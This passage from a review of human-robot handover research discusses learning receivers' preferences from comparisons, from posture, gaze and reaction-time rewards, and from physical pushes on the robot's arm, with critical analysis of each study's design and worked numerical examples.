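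The researchers also compared the learned settings with weak alternatives, drawn at random from the ranges the robot had searched. If every threshold from 5 to 20 newtons was equally likely, two-thirds of the random settings required a pull of more than 10 newtons, which everyone in Hendrich's experiment disliked. The learned settings could have won most of the comparisons because of a low threshold alone, even if 20 rounds had taught the robot nothing useful about stiffness, damping or look-ahead time. An engineer who had read the earlier experiments could have chosen a low threshold without any learning by the robot.

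Kim's comparison changed all four settings at once. Changing one at a time would show which ones matter, much as Marra and colleagues tested the effect of compliant arms separately from touch.

### Moving and standing still

In another of the paper's tests, the same number of people walked along a passage, took an object from the robot and carried on to the other side. With the moving handover, they could take the object anywhere along the way, whereas with the static one they had to enter a fixed area, and the robot started to reach only after it had recognised their right hand.

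People rated the moving handover 4.3 out of 5 for comfort on average, and the static one 3.1. The moving handover took 3.2 seconds from the start of the walk to the release, and the static one took 6.9. These large differences come from comparing a robot that follows a walking person with one that waits for them to arrive, so they do not test preference learning. A robot with hand-tuned settings might have shown the same advantage.

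The comparison also favoured the moving version because the static robot waited 2 seconds after detecting the hand to make sure it had recognised it correctly. The researchers subtracted this delay from the handover time, but people still experienced it, so the wait may explain some of the lower comfort rating. The test also does not show whether the 1,000 recordings were necessary. People would have to compare the robot with one that moves by simply tracking the receiver's hand.

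### One optimum for everyone

Kim and colleagues looked for one group of settings to suit all receivers, which they acknowledge ignores differences between people. Taller people may want the object higher, and fast walkers may need a longer look-ahead time. Kupcsik's robot adjusted to hand speed, but two people who approached at the same speed would get the same handover even if one preferred a firm arm and the other a soft one.

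People can prefer a shared setting to random ones even if it is nobody's favorite. Suppose one person likes a release threshold of 5 newtons, another likes 10, and both always choose the threshold closer to their own. A robot that learns from both might settle on 7.5 newtons. Compared with random thresholds between 5 and 20 newtons, the first person would choose that setting 83% of the time and the second 67%. The average is 75%, about the same as in Kim's experiment, although both people would prefer their own setting.

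Results for each person would help, because Kim and colleagues report only the total of 29 out of 40, which fits very different patterns. Five people may have chosen the learned settings every time while the other three chose them in only four of their 15 comparisons, or everyone may have chosen them three or four times out of five. In the first case, the shared settings would suit most people very well and a minority badly, and the robot would need separate settings for that minority.

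In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) adapted CoSpar to handle more settings, because its calculations were inconveniently slow with four and unworkable with five or more. Their version considers only one random line of combinations at a time. Six people each completed 30 trials in the exoskeleton while the method tuned six features of their walk. Their preferred step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, nearly the whole range available.

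Each person then compared their learned walk with four random ones. Four people chose the learned walk every time, one chose it three times and one only once. Overall, people chose the learned walk in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%), but the method apparently failed for one of the six. Four comparisons are too few to be certain about any individual, since someone choosing at random would pick the learned walk all four times in one case out of 16. The different step lengths could also partly reflect noise, because nobody repeated the learning to see whether they would get the same walk.

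A harder test is to compare the learned settings with ones that are only slightly different. *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (Chappuis, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2024) reports such a test. Twenty-five people shook the front foot of a four-legged robot and made ten comparisons each, from which the robot learned how far, how fast and how stiffly to shake. They then compared their learned handshake with versions that had one of these settings changed, and preferred the learned version 71.5% of the time. The percentage is almost the same as in Kim's experiment, but it is more impressive here because most random settings would have been easier to beat.

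Even this result doesn't show that people need their own settings, because they might have liked the average handshake just as much. The learned stiffness averaged 91 on a scale from 30 to 200, with a standard deviation of 22, and the altered handshakes differed from the learned ones by 40. Most people's learned stiffness was therefore closer to the group average than to the altered versions they rejected.

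An experimenter could test whether handover settings should be personalized by tuning them for each person, then having everyone blindly compare their own settings, another participant's, and a set shared by all participants. If people chose their own settings no more often than the shared ones, the extra questions needed to personalize them would not be worth asking. If people preferred the shared settings to another participant's but liked their own best, the robot could start from the shared settings and adjust them for each person with a few comparisons.

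### What it is like to teach the robot

To get personal settings, each new user has to answer questions, so it matters whether people will put up with teaching the robot. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this with 14 people aged 19 to 32. In each round, a robot arm showed them three ways of handing over a marker, cup or spoon, and they ranked the three. The robot chose from a collection of 1,000 movements, each represented by four numbers that a neural network had extracted from the collection.

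The researchers compared three ways of choosing which movements to show people for ranking. The first chose the most informative options, which are very different movements that the robot's current estimate of the person's preferences rates equally. These are easy to rank, but the person may see no improvement, because as the estimate gets better, the movements it rates equally really are about equally good, and they tend to be mediocre. The second looked for new movements near the ones people had ranked highly. Its suggestions improved over time but often looked so alike that people could hardly rank them. The researchers' own method generated many movements near the current favourites, sorted them into three groups and showed the middle of each, so that the options were both good and easy to tell apart.

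People liked this combined method best. It averaged 1.48 on a scale from 0 (last place) to 2 (first), compared with 0.89 for the method that searched near the favourites and 0.63 for the one that asked the most informative questions. People also found it easier to use than the search near the favourites, and thought the robot adapted to them more with it than with either alternative. The researchers combined these results with those from a second robot that learned expressive gestures, so the figures for handovers alone could differ.

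The method people liked best may not learn their preferences most accurately. In simulations where four numbers described each movement, as in the handover task, asking the most informative questions recovered a simulated person's preferences better, with an average agreement of 0.93 against 0.88 (1 is perfect). With 16 or more numbers, the combined method was more accurate. Bestick's robot involved a similar trade-off between learning quickly and offering comfortable handovers.

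Dennler and colleagues measured what participants thought of the teaching process, but not what they thought of the resulting handover. Participants could ask to see the movement the robot estimated was best for them, but the researchers did not have them compare it with a standard handover or one taught by another person. People could therefore be pleased with a robot that visibly improves, even if it learns a worse handover than a robot that asks less interesting questions.

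## Using posture, gaze and reaction time as the reward

Ratings and rankings interrupt the task, so a reward the robot could measure itself would be convenient. In *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023) had a robot arm pass people a mug without asking them anything. The robot scored each handover using the receiver's posture, head direction and reaction time, plus its own energy use, and searched for the settings with the highest score.

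### A score that includes the robot's effort

"Coefficiency" is a term from psychology for keeping down the combined effort of a group, even if one member has to do more. The researchers turned it into a score:

score = (cognitive term + physical term + energy term) ÷ 3

Each term runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The cognitive term has two halves:

cognitive term = ½ × (1 − reaction time ÷ duration of the robot's movement) + ½ × average attention

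Reaction time runs from the start of the robot's movement to the start of the person's. Attention is 1 while the person's head points at the mug and falls smoothly to 0 as the head turns away. The two halves of the reward have equal weight because, in an earlier study of people interacting with a robot, attention and synchrony with the robot's movements predicted their ratings about equally well.

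The physical term depends on how close the person's joints come to their limits. A joint scores 1 in the middle of its range and 0 at either end. The program averages the joint scores at each moment and keeps the lowest average, so a bad twist of the wrist counts even if it lasts half a second. The score rests on the assumption that everybody is most comfortable in the middle of their range, whereas Bestick's robot estimated a comfortable posture for each person.

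The energy term compares the robot's movement with the most wasteful one on its list, which scores 0.

Suppose the robot can hold out the mug in two ways. In option A, it makes a short movement and the receiver has to bend their wrist. In option B, it turns the mug round for them.

| Option | Cognitive | Physical | Energy | Score | Average of the two human terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.575 |
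| B | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.725 |

The robot chooses A, although B is better for the person. It would choose B if the energy term's weight were reduced from a third to less than about 27%, with the rest split equally between the two human terms.

Equal weights do not guarantee that the terms have equal influence. The energy term always drops to 0 for the most wasteful movement, but some people's posture and attention may hardly change from one handover to the next. For those people, the energy term would determine nearly every comparison.

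### Trying out twelve combinations

The robot could vary the mug's orientation (three options), its distance from the person (30 or 45 centimetres) and the duration of the movement (5 or 8 seconds), which makes 12 combinations. Finding the best one is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The robot is like a gambler who wants to find the best-paying of 12 machines without wasting too many coins on the others.

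The robot tries every combination once. After that, it always picks the one with the highest value of

value = average score so far + 0.05 × √(ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the number of handovers so far and *n* is the number of times the robot has tried this combination. The second part is a bonus for combinations the robot has rarely tried. The published formula can also shrink this bonus for combinations with steady scores, but this has no effect within 50 handovers.

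Suppose that after 25 handovers the robot has tried option A ten times and option B once. A has a value of 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71, and B has 0.65 + 0.09 = 0.74, so the robot tries B next. If B scores 0.65 twice more, its value falls to 0.70 and the robot goes back to A.

The bonus is so small that if A kept scoring 0.68, a combination that scored 0.55 on its first try would not be tried again in 50 handovers. A single distracted moment could therefore rule out a combination that the person would have liked.

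The method also assumes that the receiver's responses to a given combination do not drift over time. Huber, Rickert and colleagues (2008) found in *Human-Robot Interaction in Handing-Over Tasks* that people's reaction times to a smoothly moving robot fell over the first three handovers. Lagomarsino's robot tries each combination for the first time during the first 12 handovers, when people are still getting used to it, so those it happens to try later may look better than they are.

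### Fifty mugs per person

Twelve right-handed people took part. Their average age was 26, and none had interacted with a robot arm before. Each sat at a table, took the mug from the robot and placed it under a coffee machine, 50 times in a row. They wore a motion-tracking suit, and a button under their hand registered when they began to move. The researchers used only the right wrist and elbow to judge posture.

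Afterwards, participants said which orientation, distance and speed they found most comfortable. The researchers compared these answers with the settings the robot had settled on.

| Setting | Options | People whose preference the robot matched (of 12) | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Distance | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Speed | 2 | 9 | 6 |

That makes 25 matches out of 36, and a robot that guessed would do this well only about once in 500 experiments. But the researchers did not compare their robot with the best fixed setting, which would be harder to beat than guessing. If nine of the 12 people preferred the same distance, a robot that always used that distance would also match nine of them, without learning anything.

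They also write that the method worked well for ten of the 12 people, meaning that it matched at least one of each person's preferences. A robot that settled on a combination at random would also do this for ten of 12 people on average, so the figure is not evidence of learning.

People stated their preferences only after the 50 handovers, by which time the robot had been repeating certain settings more and more often. Some participants may therefore have named the setting they had got used to. Asking them before this repetition began, for example after the first 12 handovers, would have reduced this problem.

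Comparing scores is a more direct way to test whether the reward reflects people's preferences. Handovers with a person's preferred settings scored 4.6% higher on average, which was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). The learned combinations scored 10.6% higher than the rest at the median, a highly significant difference, but the robot had picked them because they scored well. Even if all 12 combinations were equally good, one would score highest by chance, and the robot would pick it.

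Participants were fairly positive about the robot. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.17 to the statement that they felt as comfortable as with another person, and 2.25 to the statement that the robot was awkward and unnatural. They were less sure that its movements at the end met their preferences (3.58). One participant said the robot did not make grasping easier, even though it had learned the settings he asked for.

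Participants in the mug study rated safety at 4.31, reliability at 4.25, and the robot's motion and speed at 3.79 on a trust questionnaire. Lagomarsino and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 155 people in earlier trials at two other universities. Total trust was 17.8% higher in the mug study, almost entirely because of the motion and speed items, since safety was only 1.5% higher and reliability 3.7%. The researchers conclude that the robot's behaviour fostered trust, but the two groups took part in different experiments. Nobody in the mug study tried a robot that did not adapt, so the ratings can't show whether learning improved comfort or trust.

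### Sharing effort with a robot

Lagomarsino and colleagues include the robot's energy use in a reward meant to suit the receiver because, they argue, a robot that spares people every effort may have to make long, unnatural movements, which can feel unsafe. They also argue that people act coefficiently with each other, keeping their combined effort low, and would like a robot to do the same. They cite Cakmak's experiment for the idea that people prefer humanlike behaviour in robots, but it gave that idea only weak support.

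The evidence from human pairs is stronger. *Rationality in Joint Action* (Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2019) studied 12 pairs of strangers moving a ball across a touch screen. One person dragged it to either of two gaps in a wall, and the other dragged it from there to the goal. The first person chose the route that was shorter for the pair 97% of the time when it meant more dragging for themselves, and 85% of the time when it meant more dragging for their partner. When both routes were equally long in total, the first person usually took the longer part (79%). Evidently they were not just being selfish or just being helpful.

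This experiment shows how people act, not what they like in a partner. Participants also rated how much they liked each other, and Török and colleagues found no significant relation between these ratings and coefficient choices. But nearly everyone chose coefficiently, so the data were unlikely to reveal a relation even if one existed.

People may also have been saving time rather than effort, since a shorter route on a touch screen takes less time. In a later experiment, reported in *Computing Joint Action Costs*, 55 of 60 pairs were faster when they chose the option with less total movement. *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* (Azaad and Sebanz, 2025) separated time from effort. Pairs could choose a far goal, to which one person dragged one object, or a near goal, to which both people each dragged an object at the same time. They tended to choose the near goal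 even when the two drags added up to more movement than the single one. Azaad and Sebanz conclude that people save time rather than effort, partly by choosing whatever is closer. They also found that people like acting together, which explains some of the choices. If people treat robots the same way, they would prefer a robot that saves time to one that slows down to save energy.

Receivers may not notice how hard a robot works. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people found communication less effortful when the robot's responses were correct or implicit, but they did not think the robot was making more effort in return. That study was about communication, but a robot's electricity use is surely harder to notice than its replies.

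Lagomarsino's participants did seem to value the robot's side of the score. When they compared the three terms in pairs, their choices gave the energy term an average weight of 0.41, against 0.33 for the cognitive term and 0.26 for the physical one. With these weights, option A in the example would beat option B by even more. But another part of the questionnaire described the robot's side as "the appropriateness and fluency of robot motion". If participants had this description in mind, they were asking for a robot that moves well and may not have cared how much energy it used.

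Some robot experiments have varied how much work the person does. In *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022), people collected tennis balls together with robots. They rated teams higher when the plan divided the work fairly than when it was only easy to understand. In one version, though, a fair plan sent the person to the nearest ball, so people may have liked having an easy job more than fairness.

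*A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (Faris, Tadeja and Forni, 2025) compared two ways for a robot to take an object from a person. The robot moved as if springs connected its gripper to the object, one that pulled from far away and a stiffer one that had an effect only at close range. With both springs, the robot followed the giver's hand and took the object by itself. Without the stiffer spring, it approached more slowly and the giver had to bring the object to the gripper. The giver wore an augmented-reality headset that tracked their hand and, in half of the conditions, showed where the robot was going to grasp.

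Sixteen people handed over a cardboard box three times in each of the four conditions. Twelve preferred the robot that did most of the work, citing its responsiveness and how little they had to do. The other four liked being involved and making up for the robot's inaccuracies. A split at least this uneven would occur 8% of the time if nobody had a real preference. The questionnaires on workload, usability, anxiety and absorption in the task showed no significant differences.

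This is some evidence against the idea that people want to share the effort, but the more active robot was also significantly faster. Several people were unsure when to hand the box to the slower robot. They may have disliked the waiting or the confusion more than the work. Receivers might also feel differently from givers, because a robot that does all the work for a receiver has to bring the object right up to their body.

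A direct test would have the same people take mugs from two robots, one using the full score and one using only the two human terms, without knowing how the robots differ. If people preferred the first robot even though it made them bend their wrists more, that would support Lagomarsino's argument. The researchers suggest a similar comparison for future work. The test would be more useful with a third robot that avoids jerky or roundabout movements but ignores energy, since smooth, direct movement may be all that people want from the energy term.

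### What a glance or a pause can mean

The score treats attention as a good sign because Lagomarsino and colleagues expected people to look away from the mug when the robot was annoying or hard to predict. But people also watch things that worry them. In *Towards engagement models that consider individual factors in HRI*, Ivaldi and colleagues (2015) had 56 people assemble paper rolls with a child-sized humanoid robot by guiding its arms. People who had reported a more negative attitude towards robots in a questionnaire beforehand looked longer at the robot's hands, where the contact took place. Rewarding a robot for this kind of attention could reinforce behaviour that makes people nervous.

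The signal failed for two people in the mug study. One woman forced herself to concentrate and took the mug the same way every time, although the settings were far from what she wanted. Her attention and movements gave the robot no information about her preferences, so it learned only from its own energy use. Another participant became distracted and started late when he could easily predict the robot's movements, the opposite of what the researchers had assumed. If, hypothetically, his attention were 0.5 in handovers he liked and 0.9 in ones he disliked, this would lower the score of the better handovers by about 0.07, twice the gap between options A and B.

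A slow reaction is just as ambiguous, because the receiver may be uneasy or may be politely waiting for the robot to finish. In the experiments on timing, people found an instant response from a robot slightly uncomfortable, and they might delay their own responses for a similar reason. A quick reaction doesn't prove approval either, since the robot gaze that made Moon's participants reach soonest was not the one they tended to prefer.

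Another complication is that the formula divides the reaction time by the duration of the robot's movement. If a person starts 2 seconds after the robot, the reaction score is 0.6 when the movement lasts 5 seconds and 0.75 when it lasts 8. The slower movement gains 0.025 points in the overall score even though the person behaved identically. Psychologists often make this adjustment to compare movements of different lengths, but here the robot chooses the length, so the adjustment can lead it to choose a slower movement.

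Posture is the easiest of the three signals to interpret, but it also has gaps. The score includes only the wrist and elbow, so the robot could make people raise their shoulder or lean forward without changing the score. The score also covers what the person does with the mug afterwards, which is sensible because an awkward orientation may only become a nuisance at the coffee machine. But if putting the mug under the machine always requires the worst wrist angle of the whole sequence, the physical term will be the same for every setting.

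### Checking the signals against what people say

Huber and colleagues had 12 students take wooden cubes from a robot that moved either smoothly or with a conventional industrial speed profile. People reacted faster to the smooth movement (after 0.39 seconds, against 0.50) and also said they felt safer with it. This supports reaction time as a sign of comfort, with some reservations. The researchers left four people out of the timing analysis, three of them because they corrected their reach halfway. They measured reaction time from the moment the robot reached peak speed to the moment the person did, so a change in when the robot peaked could alter the result even if the person started moving at the same moment.

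In *Physiological and subjective evaluation of a human–robot object hand-over task*, Dehais, Sisbot and colleagues (2011) recorded skin conductance, shoulder muscle activity and eye activity while a robot handed objects to a seated person with three different movements. They didn't use reaction time because they considered a handover too short and easy for it to distinguish good movements from bad ones. People's ratings favoured the movement that the researchers had designed to be safe, comfortable and easy to read, but the body signals only partly distinguished the three movements.

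Skin conductance rises when people sweat, whether from stress, alertness or surprise. In *Assessing Workers' Mental Stress in Hand-over Activities during Human-robot Collaboration*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared it with a workload questionnaire while eight people took bottles from a robot and sorted them. They scaled each person's signal so that 1 was that person's highest average in any condition.

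| Comparison | Skin conductance | Workload questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow arm | 0.67 or 0.48 | Significant effect on time pressure, performance and frustration |
| Sudden stop or arm kept close to the robot at first | 0.65 or 0.49 | Significant difference in frustration |
| Approach from the side or the front | 0.65 or 0.51 | No significant difference |

The two measures agreed on speed and sudden stops but not on direction. Lu and colleagues suggest that the group was too small, or that the two directions were too similar for people to feel a difference. The questionnaire may also have been the wrong one, because it covers demands, effort and frustration but not fear, so someone startled by an arm coming from the side had no way to report it.

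In the experiment by Biagi and colleagues, people blinked less on average with the adaptive robot than with the fixed pose (a rate of 22.3 against 23.5), in line with the group's workload ratings. Blinking is a much weaker signal for a robot that has to learn from one person, because the difference is only about 5% and, judging by the published statistics, roughly one person in four would have blinked more with the adaptive robot. If these are blinks per minute, a person would blink about twice in a five-second handover, far too few times to reveal such a small change. The robot would need many handovers with each setting before it could learn anything from blinking.

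A robot could learn what a signal means for a particular receiver by asking for ratings after the first few handovers. The participant who became distracted when he was at ease would tend to give high ratings when he looked away, so the robot could reverse the sign of the attention term in its reward. For the woman who forced herself to concentrate, the robot would find no connection between her signals and her ratings, and would have to keep asking her for ratings.

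## Correcting the robot by pushing its arm

A push on the robot's arm is deliberate, unlike a glance or a slow reaction, and it shows which way the person wants the arm to go. Researchers have studied such corrections mainly with robots that carry things and put them down. In some tasks the robot first takes a cup from the participant, but none of these experiments tests the handover itself. They show how a robot can learn from force, but not what people want when a robot hands them something.

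Robots that work near people commonly treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that people often push a robot because it is doing the task wrong, so the robot should change its plan.

### From a push to a new path

The method describes a path by its features, which are measurable properties such as the cup's height above the table or its distance from the person. The robot learns how much weight to give each feature:

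1. The robot plans the path with the highest reward under its current weights and follows it with a springy arm.
2. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the planned path in the direction of the push. The start and end stay fixed, and the path moves most at the point where the person pushed.
3. The robot adds up each feature along the planned path and along the bent one.
4. It changes each weight by the rule below.
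5. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the task.

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

The rule is an approximation based on a model of noisy choice like the one Bestick's robot used. It also assumes that pushing takes effort, so people would do it only to get a better path.

Suppose a robot carries a mug past someone at a height of 0.8 and a distance of 0.6 from them, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights for height and distance start at 0, and the step size is 1. The person thinks the mug is too high and pushes the arm down, but also pulls it slightly towards themselves. The height and distance of the bent path are both 0.5. The weight for height becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the weight for distance becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

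| Path | Height | Distance | Score with both new weights | Score if only the height weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Bent by the push | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Low, same distance | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Low and close | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

With both new weights, the robot chooses the last path, which is lower and closer to the person than the push would have moved it. The push shows the robot which way to move but not how far. In the experiments, a fixed weight on path length discouraged large detours, and people could always push the arm back.

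The robot could instead keep the bent path without learning any weights. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation in which the person wanted the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop. The learning robot followed the desired path by itself after four corrections, while the other needed more because each push changed the path only locally. Learned weights also apply to the rest of the task, so if a person pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot will stay closer to the next table too.

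### Ten people and a robot that only yields

In the first user study, ten people corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup. Across three tasks, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that yielded and then went back to its original path.

With the learning robot, people pushed with less force and for less time, and the robot's path was closer to the desired one (p < .0001 for each). The analysis apparently treats the 120 runs as independent, although they came from only ten people. The questionnaire results don't have this problem, and most of the differences in them are just as clear.

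| Quality (1 to 7, higher is better) | Robot that yields | Robot that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences are significant and the last two are not. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" and do things correctly, which suggests people could see that the robot had changed but did not understand how.

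The yielding robot was bound to do badly on understanding because it retained nothing from each push. It fairly represents common practice, but comparing against it is a weak test of the learning rule. A robot that kept the bent path would have been harder to beat, but the researchers tested one only in simulation.

The participants also did not choose what to teach. The researchers decided how the robot should carry the cup, showed people the desired path and asked them to make the robot follow it with as little pushing as possible. This let the researchers measure errors exactly, but the study tested only whether a robot can work out an instruction from people's pushes, not whether those pushes reveal what people themselves want.

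In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) let 14 people decide for themselves how a robot should carry tomatoes past an obstacle. People guided the arm along a whole path rather than pushing it briefly, then showed the speed they wanted in a separate demonstration. Most were satisfied with how the robot applied their preferences to new start and goal positions without further teaching. One person had a strict preference about height that the robot failed to capture, and gave three rounds of feedback in the first task. The study didn't compare this method with any other, so the high ratings don't show that it learns better. The method does handle speed, which Losey's method can't learn from a push.

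### When a push changes too much

An arm with seven joints is hard to push in exactly one direction. In the mug example, the person accidentally taught the robot to come closer. Losey and colleagues proposed that the robot change only one weight per push, the one for the feature that the push changed most. In the example that feature is height, so the push no longer makes the robot favor the closer of the two low paths.

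Twelve people tested this rule against the original one. In one task the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both the height and the angle needed correcting, the robot that changed one weight at a time ended up with more accurate weights. In both tasks it made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and people reported having to undo less.

When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time robot protected the cup's angle better but learned the height significantly less well. This is probably because a push meant to lower the cup sometimes tilts it more than it lowers it. The robot then changes only the weight for the angle, so it learns from the accidental tilt and ignores the intended change in height. How long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between the two rules. Participants knew which rule the robot was using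 and how it worked, which may have influenced their ratings.

### When pushes only make sense together

A person correcting a robot sometimes has to make one thing worse before improving another. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, had two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. People could push only one arm at a time. Their first push moved one arm in the right direction but squeezed or stretched the bag, and a second push on the other arm restored its shape. A robot that interprets the first push without considering the second infers that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape.

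Their method scores the whole series of pushes under each possible wish:

score of a series = sum of the rewards of the paths after each push − penalty for the total effort

In the robot's score for each possible wish, recent paths count more than earlier ones. The robot then compares this score with the best that a person with that wish could have achieved with the same number of pushes, because some wishes are easier to satisfy than others. If the bag has to be squeezed a little even in the best case, a little squeezing isn't a sign that the person wants it squeezed.

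Nine people each corrected the arms five times, and the robot had to identify which of three wishes the person had been assigned. It was right in 82% of cases when it considered the series of pushes together, in 53% when it looked only at the final path, and in 31% when it treated each push separately. The last result is no better than guessing, which would give 33%. The final path alone was not enough to identify the wish reliably, because some parts of it had the right position and others the right bag shape, but it never had both throughout.

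This task is an unusually hard case for separate pushes because it forced people to disturb the bag. In an online task with 15 people and a single simulated robot, the final path was about as informative as the series of pushes. But waiting for the final path means the robot can't improve during the task.

### Wishes outside the robot's features

Both remedies assume that the robot has a feature for what the person wants. If its only feature is height and someone turns the cup upright, any small movement up or down will change the weight it gives to height.

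Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot check whether the push was an efficient way of changing the features it knows. It calculates the weakest push that would have had the same effect on them:

confidence ∝ 1 ÷ (strength of the actual push² − strength of the weakest sufficient push²)

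In a simplified example, a person pushes with 3 newtons downwards and 1 newton sideways, and the robot's only feature is height. A push of 3 newtons straight down would have lowered the arm just as much. The squared strengths of the two pushes are 10 and 9, a difference of 1. If the sideways force is 4 newtons instead, the squared strengths are 25 and 9, a difference of 16. The confidence is inversely proportional to this difference, so it is 16 times lower, and the sideways force probably had a purpose that the robot can't represent. The robot converts this confidence into a probability that one of its features explains the push, using recorded pushes for which the researchers knew what people were trying to correct. It changes its weights less when this probability is lower.

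Twelve people corrected a cup's height or angle, and in half of the tasks the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. In those tasks, the robot came significantly closer to the desired behaviour when it checked its confidence. When it did have the right feature, the check made no significant difference. With the check, people also noticed less unwanted learning, but they did not think the robot understood them or completed the task any better. This makes sense because the check only kept the robot from learning something else, and the robot still had not learned what they wanted.

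The check can fail when two features change together. In a related test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide a cup away from their own body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths also kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for, so it inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. More varied examples would help, since the same wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of them.

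The robot also can't tell a push with an unknown purpose from a clumsy one. Someone with a weak or stiff arm may push inefficiently every time, and the robot would learn less from them than from anyone else. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) discusses a similar problem when people steer a robot by joystick. If someone can't keep a cup level, a robot that assumes they could have will conclude that they wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot that assumes people have fewer options than they do will at worst learn nothing, whereas one that assumes they have more may become certain that they want something they don't.

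Freedman and colleagues gave the opposite advice, to err towards assuming the person has too many options. The proof assumes that people always choose the best option they have, while the people in Freedman's simulations made mistakes. A robot that learns from pushes would do better to find out what the person can do than to rely on either rule.

### Moving the objects instead of the arm

When the robot lacks a feature, people can try to teach it one. In feature expansive reward learning, they guide the arm from a place where the problem is severe to one where it is absent, for instance from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls steadily along such paths. But the arm's distance from other objects changes too, so the network may learn the wrong feature.

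Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, suggest having the person move the objects instead of changing the robot's movement. The robot repeats the same path in a virtual scene while the person rearranges the objects until the path is acceptable. Because only the objects change, the robot can't mistake the correction for a preference about its speed or posture. People can also express preferences that pushing the arm can't convey, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop next to it.

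In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop, but the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When the examples were arm movements, every version of the system learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When the examples instead involved moving the laptop away, one version learned to avoid the laptop itself. It received the distances and directions between the gripper and each object, calculated with formulas the researchers wrote. Two other versions, which had to work out these relations themselves, avoided too large an area.

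In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The older method learned the same rule for open and closed cups, while the new versions could learn different rules. This result isn't evidence that moving objects works as feedback, because the examples were again arm movements. The new versions had an advantage because the researchers had given them information about which cup was open.

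The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not yet done a user study, so it is unknown whether people would think of moving the laptop, or would move it for the reason the robot assumes. For example, someone might push it aside to make room for their elbow.

Adding features can also make a robot's performance worse. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which people corrected a simulated robot arm in words. The methods used for comparison got worse over a series of corrections as they accumulated features unrelated to what people wanted. A robot that learns over months would need a way to remove features as well as add them.

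### A tug on the mug

These methods would transfer most easily to the part of a handover before the receiver touches the object. If the robot is holding out a mug and the person pushes its forearm down, they probably want the mug lower. The robot could use Losey's rule to update its weight for height and keep the new weight for the next handover. A force sensor in the wrist would help the robot distinguish a push on the forearm from a pull on the mug, because it registers only the pull.

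Once the person holds the mug, a downward tug could mean "let go", "lower" or "not like that". Suppose the robot starts with the probabilities in the second column below, which favour "let go" because most people who touch a mug want to take it. The third column gives the probability that someone with each intention would tug downwards. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Meaning | Probability before the tug | Chance of tugging downwards | Probability after the tug |
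|---|---|---|---|
| Let go | 80% | 10% | 38% |
| Lower | 15% | 80% | 57% |
| Not like that | 5% | 20% | 5% |

Someone who wants the mug lower is eight times as likely to tug downwards as someone who wants to take it, but the robot still can't be sure which the person wants. It could lower the mug without loosening its grip and check whether the person keeps pulling. Someone who wanted it lower should stop when it reaches the right height, while someone who wants to take it will probably continue. This would be safer than letting go at once, but slower.

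A more basic problem is that taking an object requires force even when nothing is wrong. Losey's method assumes that people would rather not push at all, so it treats any force as a sign that the path is wrong. Suppose someone always draws the mug 5 centimetres towards themselves as they take it. The robot would infer that it had held the mug too far away and bring it closer next time. The person would still draw it in, so the robot would keep bringing it closer with each handover.

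Bobu's confidence check would not prevent this. Pulling the mug straight towards oneself is a very efficient way to bring it closer, so the robot would be confident in its mistake. It could instead learn only from forces that differ from the person's usual pull, although that pull is partly a habit formed in response to the robot's release rule.

Interpreting several forces together seems more promising. A receiver might press the mug down and turn its handle to correct the robot, then pull to ask it to let go. The robot would have to recognise the pull immediately, though, whereas with a grocery bag it could wait for the series to end. Losey's robot could also improve its path during the 15 seconds it took to carry a cup, but a transfer is too short for that. Most of what a robot learned from forces on the mug would therefore benefit only the next handover.

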